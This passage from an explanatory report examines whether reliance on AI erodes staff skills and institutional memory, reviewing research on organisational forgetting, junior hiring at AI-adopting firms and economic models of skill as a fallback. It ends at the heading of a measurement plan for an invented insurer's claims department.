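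Using AI does not always make people worse at catching errors. Senior patent lawyers who had used Google's tool corrected a flawed draft better than colleagues who hadn't. This may be because the tool had commented on their own writing, whereas the colonoscopy AI only drew attention to a spot on the screen.

### Asking reviewers how well they check

The easiest way to find out whether staff can still catch errors is to ask them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence of students and staff at a German technical institute with their results. The study surveyed them three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, participants worked on four mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. They said whether they thought ChatGPT's solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

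In the last survey, 95.2% of answers to the easiest problem were correct, but only 47.8% of answers to the hardest problem were. On the hardest problem, participants' confidence in their answers was 34.6 percentage points higher than their accuracy. They had some sense of the limits of their checking, because their confidence that they could prove the answer was 13.8 points lower than their confidence in the answer itself, but even this lower confidence was well above their accuracy.

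The study is too small and loosely controlled to show that using AI caused any of this. It had no comparison group without AI, the participants changed between surveys, and the 47.8% figure represents only 11 of 23 people. Hümmer and colleagues also measured whether people's answers were right, which isn't quite the same as whether they could spot a mistake in the AI's answer. The study does show how wrong a company could be if it judged its staff's ability to verify AI's work by asking them.

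Employees' worries about their skills are no more reliable than their confidence. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may be right, but the evidence from colonoscopy is far less settled than those percentages suggest, and physicians who worry about losing a skill may take the most care to practise it.

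## Would a company notice if it lost institutional memory?

A company can lose knowledge even if none of its employees become less skilled. It keeps knowledge in four places and can lose each separately. *People* know things they have never written down. *Routines* turn lessons into habits, such as the payroll company's step of exporting holiday records before an upgrade. *Records* preserve the reasons for those habits. Employees also form a *network* of who knows what, so an agent with an unusual tax question knows which colleague handled the last one. If that colleague leaves, the company loses both the expert and a quick way to get an answer, but its checklists and files look the same.

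*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how managers could miss a loss of institutional memory. They see plausible output from an AI tool, conclude that it has replaced the people who used to do the work, and hire fewer of them. The company doesn't find out what those people knew until something breaks. Rohde calls the first stage "capability masking". The paper is a conceptual synthesis with no new data, so it can't show how often this happens. The best measurements of organisational forgetting come from older research unrelated to AI.

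### How economists measure forgetting

Companies usually get faster or cheaper at something the more often they do it, a pattern known as a learning curve. To allow for forgetting, economists replace the running total of past output with a stock of experience that fades:

E(t) = λ × E(t−1) + q(t)

cost per unit = A × E(t)^(−b)

E is the stock of experience, and q is the number of units the company has just produced. λ (lambda) is the share of old experience that still helps one period later, so a company with a λ of 1 forgets nothing. A is a constant, and b sets how quickly costs fall as experience grows. Benkard (2000) used this kind of model in *Learning and Forgetting* to study aircraft production, measuring experience by the number of aircraft built.

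For *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple looked for the same pattern in 36 Pennsylvania pizza stores, which they followed week by week for a year and a half. The cost of a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but that experience lost its value rapidly. Stores learnt from other stores only if they had the same owner, although all 36 belonged to one brand. They presumably shared the brand's official procedures, so the extra knowledge probably spread through contact between people.

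*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) estimates λ for ambulance companies in Mississippi. It compares how long crews took to get injured patients to hospital with how many such trips the company had made before. About 70% of a company's experience carried over from one quarter to the next. At that rate, only about 24% (0.7⁴) of it still helped after a year.

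Experience had only a modest effect on speed, so the ambulances did not become three-quarters worse. A paramedic with 50% more experience completed a typical 36-minute trip about 40 seconds faster. A company can lose experience quickly and still perform almost as well if that experience wasn't helping much.

Some apparent forgetting may also have another cause. If a shipyard switches to an unfamiliar design, its costs can rise even though nobody has forgotten anything. Early studies of the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War reported high rates of forgetting. For *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007), Peter Thompson used records from the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. His estimates of forgetting were much lower and "may well be zero".

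### What a quarterly report would show

A company with steady output could not detect forgetting from its unit costs. If λ is 0.7 and the company produces the same amount each quarter, new experience exactly replaces what fades, and costs stay flat. Researchers need long runs of data partly because forgetting shows up in costs only when output changes.

Suppose the payroll company's agents answer 75,000 tickets a quarter and retain experience at the ambulance companies' rate. Their stock of experience settles at 250,000 tickets. An AI assistant then handles half the tickets on its own, so the agents get half as much practice. Suppose also that each doubling of experience cuts the time per ticket by 20%, a much stronger effect than David and Brachet found.

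| Time since the change | Agents' stock of experience | Minutes per ticket, for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 250,000 | 15.0 |
| One quarter | 212,500 | 15.8 |
| One year | 155,000 | 17.5 |
| Eventually | 125,000 | 18.8 |

The first quarterly report would show agents taking 48 seconds longer per ticket, but the average cost per ticket would probably have fallen sharply because the assistant now answers half of them cheaply. A manager who noticed the extra time could reasonably attribute it to harder tickets, since the assistant probably took the easy ones. To separate forgetting from harder work, the company would have to compare similar tickets over several quarters, much as Thompson had to allow for different ships.

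### Losing an expert and losing a recruit

Companies already track how many people leave, but the ambulance study suggests that this count is a poor measure of lost experience. David and Brachet knew which paramedic had made each trip, so they could separate skill decay among paramedics who stayed from the loss of those who left. Each quarter, the ambulance companies retained about 77% of the experience of paramedics who stayed, compared with 37% for those who left. When a novice replaced an average paramedic, about 62% of the lost experience came from the replacement and 38% from skill decay.

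Adding each company's hiring and departure rates to the analysis barely changed these estimates. David and Brachet point out that a firm that loses a veteran would report the same turnover as one that loses a recent recruit. A better measure, which a company with good ticketing software could calculate in an afternoon, would add up the cases that departing employees had handled and give recent cases more weight.

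Departures may do less harm at the payroll company than in ambulance work, because the payroll company can save its hardest cases for its best people and its staff can search the files. Ambulance dispatchers send the nearest available crew, and a paramedic at a crash has no time to look anything up.

### Fewer juniors at companies that adopt AI

Companies also have to replace the experts they lose, and evidence is growing that firms using AI are hiring fewer people who might become experts. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements to follow about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up under 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

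Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 until early 2023, when it began to fall at the adopters. After six quarters, it was about 9% lower there than the comparison with other firms implied. Senior employment showed no such break. Adopters mostly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Their juniors became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

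One weakness is that the decline began in early 2023, before many of these firms had advertised for an AI specialist. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore tracked each firm's junior employment from the date of its first advertisement as well. It started falling about two quarters after that date and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This similar result makes it less likely that the adopters had simply over-hired during the pandemic. The decline also remained when firms were compared within the same industry, and adopters' junior jobs didn't seem unusually sensitive to interest rates.

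The fall was still surprisingly fast, since companies usually take years to reorganise work around a new technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If the managers were too optimistic about AI, some of the jobs could return. The method misses firms whose staff use AI without a specialist to install it, which probably makes the estimate too low.

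Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare occupations by how much of the work AI can do. They did not observe which employers had adopted it. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen about 16% relative to other occupations since generative AI became widely available, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that the gap had reached 19% by June 2026. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, and employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist them.

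### Disputes over the cause

Official bodies are more cautious about blaming AI for young people's difficulties finding work. Catrinescu notes that the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area mainly to a slowing economy. The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, says the role of language models "appears to be limited". Others blame offshoring or the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

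These positions conflict less than they seem. The International Labour Organization estimates that only 6.1% of young workers are in occupations highly susceptible to disruption by AI. If AI cut employment in those occupations by 19% and changed nothing else, total youth employment would fall by about 1.2%, which an ordinary recession or recovery could easily hide. So AI could matter a lot to junior programmers while barely changing the national youth unemployment rate.

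The two American studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. Payroll records measure jobs accurately but not AI adoption, while Hosseini and Lichtinger measure adoption only through job advertisements. Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced junior hiring at some firms. The size of the reduction is less certain because neither study could assign AI to employers at random.

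### Why junior hiring is not a measure of memory

A drop in junior hiring might lead to a loss of institutional memory later, but it doesn't cause one immediately, because people who have never worked at a company can't take its knowledge with them. Brookings argues that a firm that hires fewer juniors today will have fewer seniors in 15 years, and that it can't buy judgement about its own clients and history from outside.

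The number of future experts depends on how many juniors a company hires, how many stay and how much they learn. Suppose the payroll company used to hire ten juniors a year, and three stayed long enough to become experts. If it now hires six, it still gets three experts if half of them stay, but fewer than two if they stay at the old rate. Juniors at the adopting firms were less likely to leave, so the fall in hiring may overstate the fall in future experts. Weaker training could have the opposite effect, since some experiments found that people learnt less when AI did the work for them.

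A company can sometimes acquire this kind of judgement from outside, although Brookings says it can't. The payroll company could hire an experienced agent from a rival, who would already know the tax rules and could learn the company's quirks from the remaining experts. That stops working if the company waits until its own experts have gone, or if every company in the industry cuts junior hiring at once, because then rivals will have no experienced agents to spare.

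Some employers have acted on this concern. Catrinescu reports that IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff. It also changed the jobs to involve less coding and more contact with customers.

### AI as the company's memory

AI could also reduce forgetting. In David and Brachet's model, the loss from a departure depends on how much of the leaver's experience the company retains, and they note that poor records can make forgetting worse. An assistant that can search every old ticket might let a company keep far more than 37% of what a departing expert contributed. It could also spread that expertise among the remaining staff, as the support tool trained on top agents did.

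Suppose a new agent wonders why the checklist says to export holiday records before an upgrade. Without AI, the agent has to find someone who remembers or search six years of files for the right phrase. An assistant could find the account of the original incident in seconds. AI also makes records easier to create. An expert who would never spend an hour writing up a strange case might talk about it for five minutes and let the assistant draft the record.

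This could be a large improvement for many companies, which now rely on a folder of old documents and a few people who know where to look. A company that installed such an assistant and then lost several veterans might still end up with better institutional memory than it had before.

However, the assistant can find only what somebody recorded. If nobody wrote down why the company exports the holiday records, the assistant might give a plausible but wrong reason. Records also go out of date. If the software changes so that upgrades no longer affect holiday records, an accurate account of the old incident would give staff a reason to keep making an export they no longer need. The company still needs someone who knows enough to correct the assistant.

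Brookings doubts that newcomers will use AI as a personal tutor, another possible benefit, because students mostly ask it for answers. This evidence is one professor's observation, and an employer has more control than a university over the tools people use.

### What happens to experts' corrections

When an experienced agent edits an AI draft, the edit may contain the knowledge the company wants to keep. For example, the agent who felt uneasy about the failed pay run replaced the assistant's advice with a question. The ticketing system stores the reply the customer received, but it might not store the original draft, and it almost certainly doesn't store the agent's reason for changing it.

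Catrinescu writes that companies discard such corrections by default "in every deployment we have seen". The paper doesn't say how many deployments that was, so this is an experienced person's impression and not an estimate of how common the practice is. A company can easily check its own practice, though. Catrinescu suggests asking whether it keeps and reuses corrections, whether it logs approvals and rejections in a form that people or software can learn from, and whether it records what senior staff change when they sign off an AI agent's work.

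A log of corrections would also show how much the company's knowledge differs from everyone else's. A reviewer could sort 100 corrections into mistakes any competent accountant would catch and mistakes only someone who knew this company would catch. A better model from the supplier may eventually avoid the first kind. Catching the second kind takes institutional memory, which the supplier has little chance to learn unless the company passes it on.

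Who owns the corrections, as opposed to who keeps them, depends on the employment contract and the company's agreement with its AI supplier, including whether the supplier may train its models on them. Catrinescu estimates that the expertise behind the corrections costs €433,000 per expert to develop, and that the expert bears 93% of this through tuition, lost earnings and unpaid study. That share depends heavily on the assumption that experts spend five hours a week of their own time learning for 20 years. It also doesn't establish legal ownership, since a worker who paid for a degree doesn't thereby own the reports they write for an employer.

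But the calculation suggests why experts might not cooperate. A senior agent who explains every correction helps the company manage with fewer senior agents. If the company offers nothing in return, the agent can fix the draft and leave the reason blank.

### Why a loss can look like a saving

Accounting rules normally treat training as an expense and don't count staff know-how as an asset, so a company can cut both without recording a loss. Suppose the payroll company cancels $150,000 of training and doesn't replace a retiring expert who cost $100,000 a year. Its annual costs fall by $250,000, and its balance sheet shows no loss of assets. If it had scrapped a working server still valued in its accounts at $50,000, it would have had to record a $50,000 loss.

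A company's limited control over its staff is one good reason for this treatment. Another is that managers who could set their own value on staff knowledge would be tempted to inflate it. The saving may also be real. David and Brachet note that when technology changes, old experience loses value and departures cost less. The accounts don't show whether a lost expert's knowledge was obsolete or will be needed next year.

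By contrast, the downsides of preserving knowledge appear at once. Catrinescu modeled a firm that uses AI but can assign juniors a fifth of the difficult work to do without it. These apprenticeships kept up the supply of senior staff but reduced the firm's annual output by about 4% because the work was of lower quality. Without them, the firm lost no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035. Several of the model's most important inputs are unmeasured assumptions, so the dates aren't forecasts. But the order of events is plausible, and a manager whose bonus depends on the next three years would have little reason to choose the apprenticeships.

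### Possible indicators

A company could track several signs of lost memory, but few have faced any test.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Staff turnover | Leavers as a share of all staff | David and Brachet found it inadequate |
| Experience lost | Cases that leavers had handled, with recent ones counting more | Related to performance at ambulance companies |
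| Continuity after departures | Speed and quality on similar cases before and after an expert leaves | A common research method, but not validated as a routine warning sign |
| Time to resolve unfamiliar faults | Hours from report to repair, for faults with no match in the records | Plausible, not validated |
| Dependence on single experts | Share of fault types that only one current employee has solved | Similar to the truck factor, which AI-written code makes less reliable |
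| Juniors' practice | Time juniors spend, without AI, on work the AI can't do well | Proposed by Catrinescu, untested |
| Senior capacity | Senior time available for work the AI can't do well | Proposed by Catrinescu, untested |
| Rebuilding time | Years needed to train a junior to senior standard | Proposed by Catrinescu, untested |

Catrinescu's index of juniors' practice multiplies the number of juniors by the share of their work they do without AI and by the share of all work that AI can't do well. Suppose the payroll company had 20 juniors before AI, all working unaided, and half its tickets needed human judgement. Its index was 20 × 1 × 0.5 = 10. It now has 16 juniors who do 40% of their work unaided, and 40% of tickets need human judgement, so its index is 16 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 2.56. The index has fallen by about three-quarters, while the number of juniors has fallen by only a fifth.

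The index gives no credit for practice with AI, which is probably too harsh. Support agents who had used an assistant stayed fast when it failed, and some students learnt more with AI than without it. Catrinescu acknowledges that people may learn from AI-assisted work if they have to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. A company should therefore use the index as a reason to test its juniors, not as a substitute for the tests.

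Senior capacity can be more misleading. Catrinescu calculates it by multiplying the number of senior staff by the share of work that AI can't do, so it falls whenever the AI improves, even if no one leaves. In the model, capacity falls by 41% by 2035 at a firm that discards its experts' corrections, and by 67% at one that learns from them. Yet by then the first firm has lost 1.5% of its output and the second has lost none. A manager who followed this indicator alone would conclude that the firm that recorded its knowledge was worse off.

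Dependence on single experts is easier to interpret. If one agent has solved every fault involving Scottish tax codes, the company knows it depends on that agent and can ask a colleague to take the next such case. It should count the person who solved each problem, not the person who approved the AI's answer.

The time a team takes to resolve unfamiliar faults comes closest to measuring what institutional memory is for, but such faults are rare and vary in difficulty. If the payroll company has six in a year and one takes three weeks, the average depends more on that fault than on the team. As with software repairs, the average may also fall because the AI has improved, not because the team knows more. To separate these causes, the company could give the team two similar old faults that current staff have never seen, and allow the assistant and its searchable records for only one of them.

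## When does losing human skill cost a company anything?

A company could find that its staff have lost a skill and still have no good reason to restore it. Payroll clerks once worked out tax from printed tables, and few employers regret that their staff can no longer do this quickly. Before a company spends money on measuring or preserving a skill, it needs to know what would happen if the skill were lost.

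### The case for letting skills go

People have often given up a skill for a tool and been better off. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) cites research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers. Most drivers still use it, which is sensible if they rarely need to navigate without it.

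A skill that a company preserves today may also lose its value before the company needs it. AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, according to *Managing the Human Fallback*. Engineers still approve that code, but a company that paid its engineers to practise routine coding in 2025 may already have less use for that skill.

Practice also reduces output. A ticket costs the payroll company $7.50 in labour when an agent answers it alone, and $6.40 in labour and fees when the agent uses the assistant. If agents answered a tenth of the 300,000 tickets they handle each year alone to stay in practice, the company would spend about $33,000 more.

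People have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites that long record as one reason to doubt predictions that AI will erode human knowledge. The record is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show which skills a particular company can safely lose.

### When the loss does have a cost

This argument works for any skill that nobody will need again without the tool, but tools sometimes fail. Suppose that after two years with the assistant, the agents can close only three tickets an hour unaided instead of four. On a day when the assistant is down, each ticket then costs $10 instead of $7.50, which adds $3,000 across 1,200 tickets. Even if practice prevented the whole decline, the assistant would have to be down 11 days a year for $33,000 of practice to pay for itself. Judging by speed alone, the company probably shouldn't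 pay for the practice. The answer could change if agents who are out of practice also make expensive mistakes, such as telling a customer to run a payroll twice.

A supplier can also withdraw a tool or raise its price. The assistant is worth up to $1.50 a ticket to the company if the agents can still close four tickets an hour unaided, but up to $4 if they can close only three. Losing the skill therefore weakens the company's bargaining position even if the tool never fails, although competition from other suppliers would limit the damage.

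Lambiotte treats lost skill as a switching cost that people face when they stop using AI. In the model, people copy peers who are doing better. Experts adopt AI once it is worth more than their own work, but after they lose their skills, they go back only if AI's value falls to about a third of that of expert work. Anyone who returns to working alone does badly at first, so few others follow. If people relearn twice as fast, they start to return when AI is worth about half as much as expert work. A temporary low price can leave people dependent on AI after the price goes back up. A company may find it easier to return than the people in the model do, because a manager can order everyone to switch at once.

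Some work falls outside the tool's ability. When a tax office introduces a new form, the tool may give wrong advice until someone works out the right answer. Gan and Gan point out that people who take over then face unfamiliar problems, so their results on routine work may overstate how well they would handle these problems.

A company also needs skill to check independently for a tool's mistakes. A second AI model could do some of this checking, but Gan and Gan warn that it isn't independent of a human reviewer if both trust the same faulty source. If both use last year's tax threshold, for example, the second approval adds no assurance. The independent check can come from a person or a machine, as long as the checker makes different mistakes.

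Finally, experts may need a skill to teach it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who pick up tacit knowledge by working beside an expert. Suppose the best expert in an industry used to work with four novices but now needs only two because AI does some of the routine work. The other two find jobs with a weaker expert. All four novices still have jobs and output rises immediately, but only two learn from the best expert. In Ide's model, this can slow growth for generations.

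Novices would accept almost any terms to work with the best expert, but their wages can't fall below zero and they can't borrow against what they will learn, so the expert has too little reason to keep them. AI can also increase the number of novices who learn from the best expert. If it saves enough supervision time for the expert to run three projects with two novices each, six novices learn from the expert instead of four.

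### Skill as an investment

Three recent papers use mathematical models to work out when lost skill costs a company more than it saves. Their results show how a loss could arise under certain assumptions, but not how often it does, because they are not observations of real companies.

*Managing the Human Fallback* covers two periods. In each, a company decides how closely to involve a worker in a task that AI does better. Revenue per task, as a share of what a correctly completed task earns, is

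revenue = (1 − π) × [α − δh(α − s)] + πs

Here α is the share of tasks the AI completes correctly when it works, and s is the share the worker would complete alone. π is the chance that the AI fails, in which case the worker takes over. h is the worker's involvement, from 0 to 1, and δ is how much that involvement affects the result. Because s is lower than α, involving the worker reduces revenue now. But it also affects the worker's skill in the next period:

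next s = s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

γ is how fast skill fades when the AI does the work, and φ is how fast an involved worker learns. Suppose the AI completes 90% of tasks and the worker 60%, with δ at 0.1, γ at 0.3 and φ at 0.5. The table compares full involvement with none.

| | AI fails 10% of the time | AI fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks lost now, per 1,000, by involving the worker | 27 | 21 |
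| Worker's later skill if involved | 61% | 63% |
| Worker's later skill if not involved | 52% | 54% |
| Extra tasks completed later, per 1,000 | 9 | 28 |

With the more reliable AI, preserving the worker's skill loses the company 27 tasks and gains it 9, so the company should let the skill fade. With the less reliable AI, it loses 21 tasks and gains 28, so preserving the skill is worthwhile unless the more skilled worker's higher wage uses up the gain. A company that planned for more than two periods would count more of the later benefits and might preserve the skill in both cases.

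This result means that when the company doesn't have to compete for workers, the value of their fallback skill depends on how often the AI will fail, not on how good it is when it works. Fast improvement in AI therefore lowers that value only if it makes failures less frequent. If a tool writes much better replies but still goes down for a day each month, the company has the same need for people who can cope that day.

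A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain, because workers get less practice at taking over. With the same invented values, a worker has to be 67% involved to keep their skill constant if the AI fails 30% of the time, and 98% involved if it fails 1% of the time. This is a mathematical version of Bainbridge's argument about automation and lost practice.

Companies can have less reason to invest in workers' skill when workers can change employers. In the version with two competing companies, workers choose an employer again in the second period, and each company expects half of the later profit regardless of which one built the skill. A company that gives up 21 tasks to build skill then expects only 14 of the 28 tasks gained, so it stops investing. The economist Gary Becker made a similar point in 1962 about training that is useful to any employer. In one example, a company that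 invests fully in its workers' skill earns 7.47 per worker, while a rival that invests nothing earns 7.73 because it benefits from the skill the first company built.

But mobility doesn't always reduce investment. If workers care enough about learning, a company can attract them by offering jobs that build skill, and it may invest in their skills even when it doesn't need them as a fallback. The effect is strongest for workers whose ability is already close to the AI's. The model also assumes that companies pay standard wages and that people learn most from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails, and neither assumption holds everywhere.

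### When more assistance lowers output

Managers might expect that if a better tool helps every worker, average output must rise. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show how it could fall. In the simplest version of their model,

input to the task = effort + skill + AI assistance

Workers add effort until more isn't worth the trouble, so they try less when assistance is better. Effort also builds their skill. At each skill level, they move up at a rate that depends on effort and slip back at a fixed rate. With two levels, the long-run share of skilled workers is the rate of moving up divided by the sum of the two rates.

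Suppose workers stop adding effort once total input reaches 10. Each unit of input up to that point produces 10 units of output, and each unit beyond it produces 5. Skilled workers contribute 4 units of skill, and less skilled workers contribute none. Less skilled workers become skilled at a rate of 0.1 plus 0.2 for each unit of effort, and skilled workers lose that skill at a rate of 0.5.

| AI assistance | Effort of less skilled workers | Their output | Skilled workers' output | Share who are skilled | Average output |
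|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 64% | 100 |
| 8 | 2 | 100 | 110 | 50% | 105 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 120 | 17% | 103 |
| 12 | 0 | 110 | 130 | 17% | 113 |

When assistance rises from 8 to 10, output doesn't fall at either skill level, but average output drops from 105 to 103 because fewer workers are skilled. An experiment that held skill constant would find that the better tool helped. Aouad and colleagues show that this kind of drop happens only if skill fades quickly enough and better assistance slows learning by a larger percentage than it raises the skilled workers' advantage. The problem is therefore unlikely for basic skills that people rarely forget.

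The last row supports the case for letting skills decline. Once the AI is good enough, average output is at its highest even though few workers are skilled. The table also compares long-run averages, which could take years to settle. If AI improves quickly, a company might pass through the dip before its workers lose much skill.

Unreliable AI can lower output even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose a finished task is worth 100 to a worker, and doing it properly takes effort worth 30. The AI will do either the whole task or none of it, and the worker has to decide whether to make the effort before finding out which. If the AI works 60% of the time, relying on it gives the worker an average of 60, while doing the work gives 70 after subtracting the effort. The worker therefore makes the effort, and every task gets done. If the AI works 80% of the time, relying on it gives an average of 80,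 so the worker stops making the effort and only 80% of tasks get done.

The more reliable AI has lowered output by a fifth because the worker can't tell in time when it fails. A company could therefore avoid much of the loss by making failures obvious. The result also depends on how quickly extra input stops being useful. Aouad and colleagues find that for some kinds of work, a more capable AI always raises output, even if it sometimes fails.

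### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan study an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. They use d′, the measure of how well a checker tells errors from sound work, and assume that separate sources of evidence add up:

(d′)² = basic evidence + human skill + the automated checker's contribution

next period's human skill = 0.85 × current skill + new practice and training

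Practice and training cost money, and so do missed errors. The organisation chooses how much to spend on skill to minimise the total cost. In the paper's example, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, and interruptions tend to last several periods. The table shows the share of errors detected when an interruption follows a long spell of normal operation.

| Automated checker | Routine practice kept | Checker working | First failure | One period later | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
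|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker stops routine practice and keeps only a little training, because extra human skill prevents so few errors in normal operation. When the checker fails, that organisation's staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the weakest checker. They start retraining at once, and the gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods. Gan and Gan don't say how long a period is, and a company might tolerate ten weeks of weaker checking but not ten quarters.

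Over the long run, including interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker, and has lower total costs. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other. The better checker is therefore the right choice for a company that cares about its average results, but may be a bad one for a company that couldn't survive a single bad month.

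A company in the second position could instead set a minimum level of human skill. In the illustration, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. American nuclear reactor operators, for example, must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence.

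Planning to retrain people after a failure isn't enough if training is slow. Suppose a company needs a skill level of 1 throughout an interruption, loses 10% of its skill each period and has to wait four periods for new training to help. It must start with about 1.37, because skill declines three times over those four periods and 1.37 × 0.9³ ≈ 1. If it starts with 1, it falls below the minimum in the next period.

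The large gap at the first failure depends on several assumptions, including that skill fades by 15% a period unless the organisation renews it, and that people and the checker partly duplicate each other's work. If the checker instead made human expertise more useful, a better checker could lead the organisation to keep more skill. Gan and Gan chose their values for illustration rather than estimating them from a real workplace, so the fall in the detection rate to 21.5% is not a forecast for any particular company.

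### Costs that no company would record

Companies may also neglect a skill because others bear the harm from losing it. Gan and Gan's organisation with the intermediate checker catches 50% of errors at the first failure if it bears all the harm from the errors it misses. If it bears only 30%, and customers or the public bear the rest, it keeps less skill and catches 23%. The cheaper policy would therefore look better in the company's accounts than it is.

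Some losses of skill could affect a whole society. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish shared general knowledge from knowledge about one person's situation. An investor, for example, needs to know both how bonds work and how much risk they can take. People usually learn both together, and what they learn about bonds can help others, but they have little reason to consider that benefit when they decide how much to learn.

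AI that gives good personal advice reduces the need to learn, so people add less to the shared stock. Acemoglu and colleagues measure that stock by its precision, X, meaning how accurately it describes the world:

1 / next X = 1 / (X + new learning) + change in the world

The last term is there because old knowledge goes out of date. Suppose it equals 0.05. If people add 1 unit of learning each period, X can stay at 4. If they add only half a unit, X declines but doesn't collapse, eventually settling at about 2.9.

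When there is less shared knowledge, personal learning becomes less useful, so people learn even less. In the model, this cycle can reduce shared knowledge to zero if a 1% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than 4%. If effort falls by less than that, shared knowledge declines but settles above zero. In both cases, more accurate AI can improve welfare up to a point and reduce it beyond that.

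A software company could contribute to this loss without noticing. An engineer might spend a day fixing a rare bug and then post an explanation that helps developers elsewhere. If an AI agent fixes the bug instead and nobody posts an explanation, the company records a cheaper repair. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. That decline fits the model, but it doesn't prove that programmers know less, since some may have got the same answers privately from AI.

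The collapse itself is much more speculative. It depends on how sensitive learning effort is, which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out nobody has measured. The main version of the model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge. That is hard to defend as a general rule, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that AI helps scientists design new proteins. In an extension where AI does produce some general knowledge, shared knowledge no longer falls to zero. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that adding them would change its results on stability.

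A single company can do little about a loss on this scale, and its own tests wouldn't detect one. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better sharing of human knowledge always raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely, which is a reason for governments and professional bodies to support shared records of what people learn.

### Which skills are worth measuring

A company can't test everything its staff know, and most skills don't need testing. It should measure a skill if staff may have to use it without AI, ordinary work with AI no longer gives them enough practice, and losing it would do serious harm before the company could relearn it or hire someone who has it. It should also measure the skills experts need to train newcomers, because it may not discover the harm until those experts have left.

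The table applies this rule to the payroll company, assuming that the assistant now does most of the routine work.

| Skill | If staff lost it | Worth measuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a polite reply | Replies are slower or clumsier during an outage | No |
| Remembering tax thresholds | Agents look them up on the tax office's website | No |
| Noticing that a second pay run would pay people twice | The money leaves before anyone can correct the mistake | Yes |
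| Diagnosing a new kind of failed pay run | Customers' employees go unpaid while the agents relearn | Yes |
| Teaching newcomers to diagnose faults | The company has no successors when its experts leave | Yes |

The rule identifies skills to measure, but it doesn't require the company to preserve them whatever the cost. Testing 40 agents for half a day a year would cost about $4,800 in their time, compared with $33,000 a year for regular practice. If the agents could still spot a dangerous pay run, the company could skip the extra practice. If they couldn't, it could compare the cost of practice with that of other protection, such as software that blocks duplicate payments. Once such software worked reliably and didn't depend on the assistant, the company could stop testing that skill.

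## What would a company have to measure over several years?

A company that wants to know whether AI is eroding its staff's critical skills has to start measuring before the tool arrives, because it can't test their earlier abilities afterwards. In an invented example, an insurer's claims department has 400 handlers in 40 teams of ten. They decide claims for damaged cars and homes, and will soon get an AI assistant that reads each file, flags anything suspicious and drafts a decision. The department's measurement plan mostly follows the testing protocol proposed in Gan and Gan, which nobody has yet validated.

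### Choosing the skills and taking a baseline

The department picks three skills. Handlers have to notice when following a draft would mean paying for damage the policy excludes or refusing to pay for damage it covers. They have to settle claims unlike any in the files, such as a flood that began with a neighbour's burst pipe. Senior handlers also have to teach newcomers to do both. The department leaves out letter writing, where a lapse does little harm, and memory for policy limits, which staff can look up.

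Gan and Gan would have the department specify which errors staff must catch, how soon, and what information they would still have without the tool. The department might decide that handlers with only the file and the policy should catch 80% of wrong decisions before any money is paid, while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of sound ones. Its tests should also resemble the work staff would face if the assistant failed. If the assistant is most likely to fail on a new type of policy, a test of routine claims will make the staff look better prepared than they are.

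Before the rollout, every handler takes a test without AI. The test has 25 shortened claim files that no handler has seen, and five of them contain a planted mistake. Two experts settle the right answer to each file beforehand. Handlers do a practice round first, because people often improve at a test just by getting used to it. The department also looks up how long earlier recruits took to reach the required standard, so that it can compare them with recruits who learn with AI.

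### Introducing the tool in random order

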